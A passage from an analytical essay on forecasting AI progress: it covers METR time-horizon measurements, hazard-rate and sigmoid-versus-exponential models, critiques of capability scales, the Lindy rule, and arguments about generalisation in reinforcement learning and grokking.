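Suppose h is one hour and β is 1. The AI's odds of success are then 2 to 1 (67%) on a 30-minute task, 4 to 1 (80%) on a 15-minute task, and 1 to 2 (33%) on a two-hour task. METR found something close to this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The first version of its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reported a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for the model.

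The last step is to plot the logarithm of h against each model's release date and draw a straight line through the points. In the paper, horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Release dates are not used to estimate h, so the formula does not force the trend to be exponential.

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that a one-hour horizon means the AI can replace an hour of human labour half the time, usually working much faster than a human. People often misread it as meaning that the AI can work alone for an hour.

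Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no ceiling at 100%, but the test eventually runs out of long tasks. If an AI passes nearly every task, the length at which it would succeed half the time lies among the few longest tasks or beyond them, and small decisions in the analysis can change the estimate a lot. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical setting cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. A discussion of the forum post *How to game the METR plot* quotes METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Saturation therefore widens the error bars on METR's chart and need not flatten the line. METR's later expansion of the task set to 228 tasks only postpones the problem.

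### One improvement on three scales

Many tasks consist of a chain of steps, and one uncorrected mistake anywhere ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability p^n. Setting p^n to 0.5 gives the 50% horizon, in steps:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

The table shows this calculation for four levels of accuracy. The last column shows how the same model would score on a test with only 100-step tasks.

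| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon, in steps | Score on 100-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point of accuracy, which would look flat on most charts. The same improvement multiplies the horizon by ten. This is because the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, and the error rate has fallen tenfold. If developers halve the error rate every seven months, accuracy will level off towards 100% while the horizon doubles every seven months. The 100-step test has a third shape: the score stays near zero, leaps up and then saturates. (The claim that some sudden "emergent" abilities are artefacts of the metric relies on the same effect.)

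*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the horizon formula and then tests the assumptions behind it. The researchers gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with an assigned number. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the researchers had supplied both the facts and the plan, the models could make mistakes only in carrying out the plan.

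All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best of these openly available models, the share of runs without an error fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, so its accuracy was dropping as the run went on. In a test of why, inserting more wrong answers into the record of earlier turns led the models to make more mistakes at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering did not.

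Sinha and colleagues also measured how long a list leading models could add up in one go while still getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If accuracy were constant across steps, it would be about 99.99% per step for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish the two models, even though GPT-5 can add up a list about five times as long.

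The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, since real projects can have several correct plans. Their scoring also gave models no credit for noticing and fixing a mistake. A model that can correct its mistakes may have a much longer horizon than its accuracy per step suggests, so the formula does not reliably predict where horizons must stop.

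### Whether failures come at a constant rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same idea to METR's data, using minutes of human work instead of steps. If an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of work, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. That amount is the AI's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon, and under this assumption doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

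This model has one adjustable number for each AI, so the 80% horizon should always be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. In METR's data, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough, given the noise. He judged the overall fit by eye and called for a formal test.

The test went against him. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

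p = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. So people are more likely to succeed at very long tasks than an AI with the same 50% horizon.

The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. An AI with a 50% horizon of one hour would have a 99% horizon of 52 seconds at a constant failure rate, 36 seconds under METR's formula with β equal to 1, and 3 seconds under a Weibull curve with k equal to 0.6. Hamilton found that METR's formula fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but not by enough to establish which is right, and Ord concluded that horizons at 99% are deeply uncertain. Extrapolations from the 50% horizon are therefore a weak guide for anyone who needs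 very reliable AI.

The failure rate may only appear to fall. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and each kind has its own constant failure rate. As tasks get longer, the AI fails nearly all the hard ones, so most of its remaining successes are on easy ones, and the average failure rate drops even though neither kind's rate has changed. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of METR's kind can always come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates if β is 1 or less. Such a curve is even compatible with a failure rate that rises within each task.

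Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks of equal length differ. Zhao used them, along with assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and found evidence against a falling failure rate for the five leading models in METR's first release. In the second release, the result depended on how METR had obtained its human completion times.

A more direct approach is to vary the length of one task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this over 10,664 runs and found that a constant failure rate per step fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff pattern, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to some critical length. A constant rate is therefore a fair first approximation within a task, though Sinha and colleagues' results show that it can be badly wrong.

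### Equal multiples are not equal gains

METR's formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so going from a 3-minute task to a 30-minute one adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line with a flexible rising curve, the same for every AI, and fitted its shape to the data.

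The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a typical 20-minute task in METR's set is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. An AI whose horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their curve by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The curve did better than the straight line on all twelve of their accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of GPT-4's era, and for the strongest AIs the two methods gave nearly the same curves. The flat stretch is therefore mostly a problem for interpreting the older results on the chart.

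The same thing could happen again at greater lengths. METR has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and nobody knows how much harder a 100-hour task is for an AI than a 50-hour one. Even if ability keeps improving at the old pace, horizons will grow more slowly if difficulty rises steeply at those lengths, and people may see this as saturation. They may see acceleration if difficulty barely rises, because horizons will then grow much faster.

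Length is also only part of what makes a task difficult. When an AI tried the same task several times, the attempts all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. If METR's formula gave the right chance for each task and the attempts were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. So a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks largely means that the AI can reliably do about half of them. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss accounted for these differences between tasks and found that doing so changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

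### Lewis's objection to every scale

Gregory Lewis made a more general objection in August 2026, in an essay that Nguyen and Fithian list among the critiques of METR's chart. Lewis argues that AI capability has no interval scale, on which equal steps always stand for equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale, since going from 10 to 11 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 21. Somebody who gets six out of ten questions right on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than somebody who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. The scores support a ranking and little else. A claim that progress is speeding up needs more than a ranking, because it means the latest step was bigger than the one before.

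The ECI seems to offer such steps. Epoch AI fits the following formula to the scores of many models on many benchmarks:

score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Lewis objects that the S-shaped function σ determines the size of the steps in C, and that Epoch AI chose σ by convention. Another S-shaped function could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. If each benchmark could have its own function, the data would determine only the order of the models.

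People also design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have an α about 1.5 times as high, on average, as older ones. Many of them test reasoning, which the newest models are trained to do. Lewis suspects that this shift contributed to the faster growth in the ECI from 2024, but calls the evidence far from conclusive.

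Lewis shows that a model's time horizon can be recovered almost exactly from the share of METR's tasks it passes. The horizon doubles with about every six points on that score. The leading models' scores have risen in roughly a straight line, though more steeply since 2024, and converting them into human time turns this rise into an exponential. Lewis proposes that the exponential comes from people, because the time they need grows very rapidly as a task gets harder for them.

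Lewis also gives an example to show why treating horizon length as capability would be odd. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more capability than the whole previous history of AI. The example is effective against that literal reading, but less so against measuring capability by the logarithm of the horizon. The update added 1.3 doublings on that scale, but progress on it has been linear, not exponential.

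### What a change of scale leaves intact

Some features of a curve are the same on any reasonable scale. Let y be one measure of AI and let z = g(y) be another, where g is smooth and always increasing. By the chain rule,

dz/dt = g′(y) · dy/dt

Rescaling a performance measure y to g(y) can bend its curve either way, because g′(y) can grow or shrink as y grows. If y doubles every year, y curves upwards, its logarithm is a straight line, and the logarithm of its logarithm bends downwards. Whether a curve shows gradual acceleration or gradual slowing therefore depends on the choice of scale.

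A sudden change in slope, however, shows up on both scales. Suppose a new training method suddenly doubles the slope of y. The value of y is the same just before and just after the change, so g′(y) is the same too, and the slope of z also doubles. A complete standstill also shows up on both scales, because when the slope of y is zero, so is the slope of z. The arrival reading depends least on the choice of scale, because whether an AI has overtaken human experts on a given test depends only on the order of their scores.

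The argument fails if the scale itself creates a bend in the curve. METR's tasks of under a minute come from a separate suite, and Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates where that suite meets the longer tasks. Lewis points out that the leading models crossed this boundary at about the time their horizons began to grow faster. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply than the short ones, steady progress would produce a bend at that boundary.

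Comparing developers could help settle which explanation is right. A corner in the scale would bend every developer's line at the same score, whenever the developer reached it, while an advance that spread quickly through the industry would bend the lines at about the same date, whatever their scores. But each developer releases only a few models a year, and with so few points it is hard to tell a corner from a tight curve.

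### The case for time horizons and the ECI

The best defence of the time horizon as a measure is that hours of human work matter in their own right. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will handle month-long projects does not need equal steps on the scale to represent equal gains in ability. The horizon reaches a month on the same date whether the axis is linear or logarithmic. Forecasting that date still requires an assumption about how the curve will continue, and a straight line on a logarithmic chart has fitted past data well.

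Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential, and one of their results supports METR's chart. Their method also estimates each AI's ability directly (θ in the first formula above). Once stretched and shifted to fit METR's scale, these estimates matched METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. Each doubling on METR's chart therefore multiplies an AI's odds of success by about the same factor on every task in the set. This makes the chart's scale a real interval scale, though only for success on these tasks. Lewis accepts that such scales can exist for answering test questions but denies that they carry over to capability in general, and no amount of data from METR's tasks could show that they do.

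The trend is also fairly robust to errors in the human times. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for using contrived tasks and a small, biased sample of people. The sample does matter. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would be too. With a doubling time of seven months, AI would then reach any given horizon about 16 months later than the chart suggests, but the slope would be the same. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single model's horizon.

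An error that varies with task length changes the slope of the curve. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to another set of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their original tasks. They suspect that the people who estimated task times for SWE-bench Verified underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, which would make the weaker models' time horizons too short and growth appear too fast.

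The trend held up better in other checks. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. AI systems did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, but improved on them at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau. These checks all used METR's own tasks, and even the messiest of those are less messy than most office work.

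The ECI does not require data on how long tasks take humans, and it draws on many benchmarks, so when one saturates, harder ones can still separate the leading models. It is therefore a good way to tell which of two models is more capable across many tests, even if Lewis is right about its steps. However, it is not fully independent confirmation of METR's trend, because both measures use the same S-shaped formula and rely heavily on programming and reasoning tasks.

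Lewis considers economic figures the least bad alternative, since people already care about unemployment or output and can interpret them without a theory of capability. But those figures also depend on prices, laws and how quickly companies adopt new tools, so they could stay flat for years after AI became able to do the work.

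## The argument that progress is already levelling off

The most developed argument that progress is levelling off uses METR's own time horizons. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid, rather than METR's exponential, to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025. If they are right, growth had already been slowing for eight months when they published their preprint in February 2026.

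The three researchers, all at the University of Pennsylvania, write that continued exponential growth is plausible and that nobody can rule out either curve from the data alone. They say their goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast" but to show how fragile existing forecasts are, because these already influence policy and people's choices of education and career.

The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The preprint's title was phrased as a question and included the words "A Competing Hypothesis". The abstract barely changed. It now describes the work as a position paper (one that argues for a view) instead of a note, and a new last sentence calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts and for better academic discussion. It still states that the inflection point has passed and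 that the paper doesn't offer a rigorous forecast.

### Two technologies multiplied together

The single curve has the form

h = γ · σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

where h is the 50% time horizon, d is the model's release date, σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula, and γ is the ceiling. The other two numbers set the steepness and the midpoint.

This curve only describes the data. Ge and colleagues also propose an explanation, which is the stronger half of the argument. Language models improved exponentially for some years, they suggest, because developers kept adding data and parameters, until further scaling became too expensive. Then OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and training models to reason led to a second period of rapid improvement. Technologies often improve fastest soon after their introduction, so this second period should slow down as well.

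They turn this into a formula with two parts:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here b is base ability and r is reasoning ability. Each follows its own sigmoid from 0 to 1, and r counts only for models that reason before answering. At its maximum, reasoning ability multiplies the horizon by 1 + γ₂. Ge and colleagues multiply the parts because reasoning needs a strong base model. They fitted the formula to the models' passes and failures on METR's tasks. By their estimate, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning ability would pass its own on 6 June 2026.

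Anyone who extends METR's line by five years therefore assumes that developers will keep finding methods as productive as reasoning. Ge and colleagues accept that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade but see no guarantee of more. Ord's argument that the boost from RL is temporary also supports a slowdown, and it relies on compute budgets rather than on curves fitted to horizons.

Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about products of sigmoids. If several technologies follow sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time, the product of those sigmoids grows exponentially until the first inflection point. After that it keeps growing, but at a falling rate, as one technology after another flattens. After the last inflection point it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

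The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. If three technologies each start growing at a rate of 1, their product starts at a rate of 3, drops to about 2 when one has flattened, then to 1, and finally to 0. On a noisy chart, the long middle stretch could easily look exponential.

The theorem cannot show that AI will level off, because it assumes a fixed list of technologies that each have a ceiling, and the product of a fixed number of capped factors must level off. Its simplified version also doesn't match recent history, since it only allows the growth rate to fall, whereas METR's time horizons seem to have grown faster since 2024. The fitted formula avoids this problem because of the 1 inside the brackets. Reasoning contributes almost nothing while γ₂·r is far below 1, then raises the growth rate for a time, and finally contributes only a constant factor.

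### What the errors measure

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error. This is the squared gap between the curve and METR's horizon in minutes, averaged over the 15 models.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 |
| Two-part formula with sigmoids | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 |
| Two-part formula with splines (flexible joined curves) | 511.80 |
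| Two-part formula with exponentials | 2,874.67 |

The square roots are easier to interpret. The single sigmoid typically misses by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18.

That comparison is less decisive than it looks because it measures error in raw minutes, which depends almost entirely on the models with the longest horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had one of 8.6 minutes, so missing Claude's horizon by 15% adds more error than predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where a miss by a factor of two counts the same for every model. The line was therefore never meant to minimise the error in the table, while the single sigmoid had the lowest error because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise it.

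The last row of the table shows how misleading the comparison can be. If reasoning adds nothing, the two-part formula with exponentials becomes a plain exponential, so it could have matched METR's error of 340 if the researchers had fitted it for that purpose. They fitted it to passes and failures instead, and its error was more than eight times as large. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that such differences make the comparison unfair.

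They also measured every error on the data they had used to fit the curves. A logistic curve with a very distant ceiling is practically an exponential, so the best logistic always fits that data at least as well as the best exponential. The two-part formula has even more adjustable numbers. Kwa and colleagues had considered more flexible curves for METR's paper but rejected them because, with only 12 frontier models, they expected the curves to overfit, or follow the noise. They added that, without evidence of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible" to predict when or if a plateau will come.

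A fairer test is how well each curve predicts data it wasn't fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves this way on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of them. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. Ge and colleagues also attribute recent progress to reasoning, but expect its effect to wear off.

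### The curve at both ends

If the forecast is right, later models should stay below the ceiling. Ge and colleagues plot the ceiling without giving its value, but METR's published horizons allow a rough estimate. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 59 minutes in February 2025. A logistic curve that passes through both points and has its midpoint on 6 June 2025 levels off at about three hours.

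Small changes in either horizon would change that estimate considerably, but the ceiling can't be anywhere near 12 hours. The curve's mean squared error of 27.37 across the 15 models means that it misses none of them by more than about 20 minutes. A curve with the same midpoint and a 12-hour ceiling would miss either o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet by more than that.

The three-hour curve fails for the oldest models. It puts GPT-2's horizon at about a thousandth of a second, but GPT-2 passed 40% of METR's shortest tasks, which mostly take a person between 2 and 15 seconds. Some of those tasks were multiple choice, but lucky guesses can't account for a gap that large. This relative error is enormous, but it barely affects the curve's fit when error is measured in minutes.

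The preprint's ceiling of about three hours fails for newer models too. Its 15 models don't include Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had measured before the preprint came out. METR's estimate of nearly five hours was above the ceiling, although the uncertainty extended well below three hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the same month as the preprint, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, four times the ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with a warning that METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

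METR used a larger set of tasks for these later models, so their horizons are not strictly comparable with the 15 used to fit the curve. For the curve to still hold, the change of tasks would have to explain a fourfold difference, which seems unlikely.

The two-part formula allowed for more growth. Ge and colleagues report that its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. If horizons had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, they would have reached about five hours by June 2026. The formula puts reasoning ability at half its maximum that month, so it could at most double the horizon afterwards, to about ten hours. Base ability might add a little more, but by then it would be 18 months past its own inflection point. Opus 4.6 therefore exceeded this version's likely ceiling too, several months before growth in reasoning ability was projected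 to start slowing.

METR's original exponential also did badly, as it would have given Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over three hours. The new releases rule out a plateau at a few hours, but they don't confirm a seven-month doubling time or rule out a higher plateau. A new sigmoid fitted to the longer series could have a later inflection point and a higher ceiling.

### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

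Forecasters in other fields have repeatedly had to revise their ceilings in this way. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, found that sigmoids fitted to early data tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. When they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, later forecasts kept giving later inflection points until the epidemic reached its real one.

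Peak oil is their main historical example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent world peak ever since, but production kept rising. Another example is a July 2020 paper on COVID-19, which predicted about 14 million infections worldwide in total. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

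A little algebra shows why this happens. Take a logistic curve with ceiling K and the exponential that it resembles at the start. Dividing one by the other gives

logistic / exponential = 1 − y/K

So when the logistic curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, it lies only 10% below the exponential.

| Logistic curve's height, as a share of its ceiling | Gap below the matching exponential | Time left to the inflection point, in initial doubling times |
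|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

With a doubling time of seven months, a curve at 10% of its ceiling is about 22 months from its inflection point. To predict the slowdown at that stage, a forecaster would have to detect a 10% gap between the curve and the matching exponential, but the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans a factor of 11. The forecaster also doesn't know the matching exponential, and a fit with a slightly lower growth rate would hide most of the gap.

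Stuart Armstrong, one of Sandberg's co-authors, goes further in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*. Three perfect measurements would pin down a logistic curve completely, so if noise were the only problem, more data would eventually solve it. But nobody knows that the curve is logistic. Armstrong describes growth of this kind as

dy/dt = k · H(y) · y

where the damping term H starts at 1 and falls to 0 as y approaches the ceiling. In a logistic curve, H falls in a straight line from the very beginning. In other sigmoids it falls slowly at first, or stays at 1 for a long time and then drops quickly. Estimating the ceiling requires knowing the shape of H, which has hardly any effect on the early data.

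Sandberg and colleagues give an extreme case in which H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half its ceiling. Until then the curve is a pure exponential, and nobody could learn anything about the ceiling from it, even with infinitely many perfect measurements. In a milder case, an epidemic spreads through two groups of people, at first mainly through the smaller one. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two such epidemics that matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply, because the larger groups differed in immunity and in how fast the disease developed.

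Something similar could happen in AI if the eventual limit has little to do with whatever drives growth now. Limited supplies of chips or electricity, for instance, might not affect horizons until companies ran short. For such cases, Sandberg and colleagues recommend studying the mechanism. If damping is likely to build up steadily or later on, they recommend treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, which is what the three-hour ceiling turned out to be.

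The same uncertainty affects people who expect faster growth. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four shapes to METR's newer data: a straight line in ability (exponential growth in horizons), two curves that could bend upwards, and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four predicted held-out results about equally well. The straight line reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, one of the upward-bending curves reaches it in November 2027, and the S-curve almost never reaches it. Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date, but the data barely changed the estimate of that date from the initial assumption.

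Everyone in this debate agrees that growth must stop somewhere, so what matters is how high the limit is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that a formula for faster-than-exponential growth may hold for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capabilities if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point. A limit that high would not reassure someone worried about AI reaching expert level.

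### Alexander's reply and the Lindy rule

Scott Alexander wrote *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* in May 2026 as a reply to people who dismiss forecasts because all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. He agrees that they do, but argues that this doesn't help anyone predict when growth will slow. His examples include United Nations forecasts that repeatedly predicted birth rates would stop falling, though they continued to fall, and energy forecasts that predicted every year that solar installation would level off, though it kept growing. He ranks Ge and colleagues first among those who made this mistake, and includes a chart in which the next model released is far above their curve.

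Alexander's criticism of their curve is fair, but it is less fair to their paper, which offered a plausible alternative that he treats as a prediction. His examples are also all failures, so they show that early calls of a plateau can go badly wrong, but not how often they do.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what produces it. If we don't understand that, he proposes using the Lindy rule, under which a trend will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. By that rule, it would last about another seven years, and he puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

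To get that number, assume that today is a random moment in the trend's total life. If the trend is a years old, it will end within the next x years only if today falls in the last x/(a + x) of its life. The chance of that is

x/(a + x) = 1 − a/(a + x)

With a = 7 and x = 2, this is 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or 22%. The chance that the trend lasts another seven years is 7/14, or 50%.

Seven years is therefore the median, although Alexander states the rule as an average. The average under this formula is infinite, because a small share of trends last for an extremely long time. The formula is one of a family called Pareto distributions, and another of them does give an average of seven more years. Under that one, the chance of surviving two more years is (7/9)², or about 60%, so the chance of ending within two years is about 40%. Alexander admits he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean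 for AI.

The start date matters even more.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Ends within two years (median rule) | Ends within two years (average rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, as for Patel's imagined observer | 14 years | 13% | 23% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| September 2024, release of o1-preview | 1.7 years | 54% | 79% |

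Alexander calls the 2019 date somewhat arbitrary and says the trend's age should be measured from the last time it changed shape. If reasoning models sped up progress, as Epoch AI concluded, that favours the last row, where the trend is more likely than not to change again within two years.

But the rule only estimates how long a trend will keep its shape, and a trend can end by speeding up as well as by levelling off. So under Alexander's own assumptions, the chance of a slowdown within two years is at most 22%, and the rule can't be used to work out how much lower it is.

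It is also doubtful that we are observing the trend at a random moment. People argue about the end of a trend when the trend is conspicuous or has become expensive, and that may happen mostly near the end. Sandberg and colleagues cautiously accept reasoning from a random moment to estimate dates, but not heights. A sigmoid is near its bottom or top most of the time, so a random moment is least likely to fall halfway up. A fit to early data that puts the present near the midpoint is therefore suspicious.

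AI is not a complete mystery either, because forecasters know roughly how fast companies can build data centres and how much the centres cost. The expected slowing of compute growth is a reason to depart from the Lindy rule, which Alexander offers only to people who reject explicit models based on such information.

### Stacked sigmoids

A series of sigmoids can look like one long exponential if a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. Alexander's example is the airspeed record. Engineers improved propeller aircraft until the design approached its limits, then did the same with turbojets and ramjets. The record rose through three or four generations and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Alexander suggests it stopped because nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop the next generation.

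Ge and colleagues describe AI in almost the same way, with reasoning taking over from the scaling of base models. The disagreement is over how much to infer from past successes.

Suppose each new method eventually multiplies the time horizon by ten and then yields no further gains. At one doubling every seven months, a tenfold rise takes about 23 months, so to stay on the exponential, developers would need a new method of that size roughly every two years. Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months from the newer data, which would require one every 14 months. If a method arrives a year late, horizons stay flat for a year, and during that time the chart looks the same as it would if they had reached a permanent ceiling.

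According to Ge and colleagues, developers have made this kind of switch only once since 2019, from scaling to reasoning. One switch is far too few to estimate how often new methods arrive.

The count depends on how finely one divides the technology, though. Ge and colleagues say that their two parts could be split further, into components such as data, training algorithms and network design, but that outsiders know too little about the leading models to do it. If progress comes from dozens of small improvements, some will start while others run out, and progress won't depend on the timing of any one of them. Amodei's "Big Blob" argument goes further and treats clever methods as minor next to compute and data. If he is right, RL is another place to apply compute and data, and the exponential depends much less on a new invention every two years.

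## What a threshold in generalisation is

Amodei can treat RL as one more place to apply compute and data only if RL also improves models at tasks they never practised. Developers have to build a training environment with a way of scoring the result for each kind of task, and they cannot build one for every job. Amodei expects models to generalise once RL covers enough kinds of task, because he saw something similar happen with text.

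### The argument from GPT-1 and GPT-2

He set out the argument to Patel in four steps:

1. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of text, which Amodei remembered as about a billion words of fan fiction. Getting better at that text did little to help the model with other kinds.
2. For GPT-2, the company collected web pages linked from Reddit, a much broader range, and the model started to generalise.
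3. Developers began RL with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks.
4. RL will therefore generalise more and more as well.

Amodei's claims about GPT-1 and GPT-2 are first-hand observations. He recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing linear regression (fitting a straight line to data), though it had never seen that exact problem. But comparing GPT-1 with GPT-2 doesn't isolate the effect of broader training data, because GPT-2 was also a bigger model trained on more text.

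The spread of RL to more tasks is also an observation, and published work supports it. *AgentMercury* (2026) describes an RL training set of 3,200 tasks in simulated businesses, covering 2,313 environments and 1,438 industries. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers want such variety because models trained in environments that are too alike may learn surface patterns instead of skills that carry over.

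The last step is an analogy, which Amodei introduced with "I think". It could fail because variety is harder to get in RL. The web contains countless tasks that people wrote up for their own reasons, whereas developers have to design RL tasks and a way to score them. But RL starts from a model that has already learned to generalise in pre-training, while GPT-1 started from random weights, so generalisation could be easier the second time.

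Patel, drawing on the views of the RL researcher Rich Sutton, objected that a system with the core of human learning would not need a special environment to learn Excel or a web browser. Amodei replied that developers don't intend the environments to cover every skill, just as they don't intend pre-training to cover every possible sentence. He conceded that models need far more data than people do, called this a genuine puzzle and guessed that it wouldn't matter. The objection is mainly about how efficiently models learn, so broad training could still produce generalisation, even if it takes far more data.

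Amodei did not say how sudden the change would be. He said GPT-2 generalised "only when" its training text was broad, which sounds like a threshold, but he expected RL to generalise "increasingly", which could be gradual. A threshold is a stronger claim, because it means that training hardly helps with new tasks until it reaches a certain amount of variety, and then helps with most of them.

Researchers have reported sudden changes as a single model trains for longer, as models get bigger, and as the training tasks become more varied. They call all of these changes phase transitions, after physical changes such as freezing.

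### Jumps during training

The best-known jump during training is grokking, in which a model first memorises its training data and only much later learns the rule behind it. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) on division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then wrap around to 0, like the hours on a clock, so 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. They trained the model on half of the 9,312 possible divisions and tested it on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the model had to work out the structure from the equations alone.

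The model got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of its weights). On the half held out of training, it showed little sign of learning until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million steps to reach the same accuracy. The rise looks abrupt on the usual chart because the horizontal axis is logarithmic. On a linear axis, it would take up most of the run.

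The long delay occurs mainly when data are scarce. In a related task, with a quarter to a third of the equations in the training set, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training and held-out equations rose at roughly the same time. For one formula, the model did not learn the rule within the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the cases.

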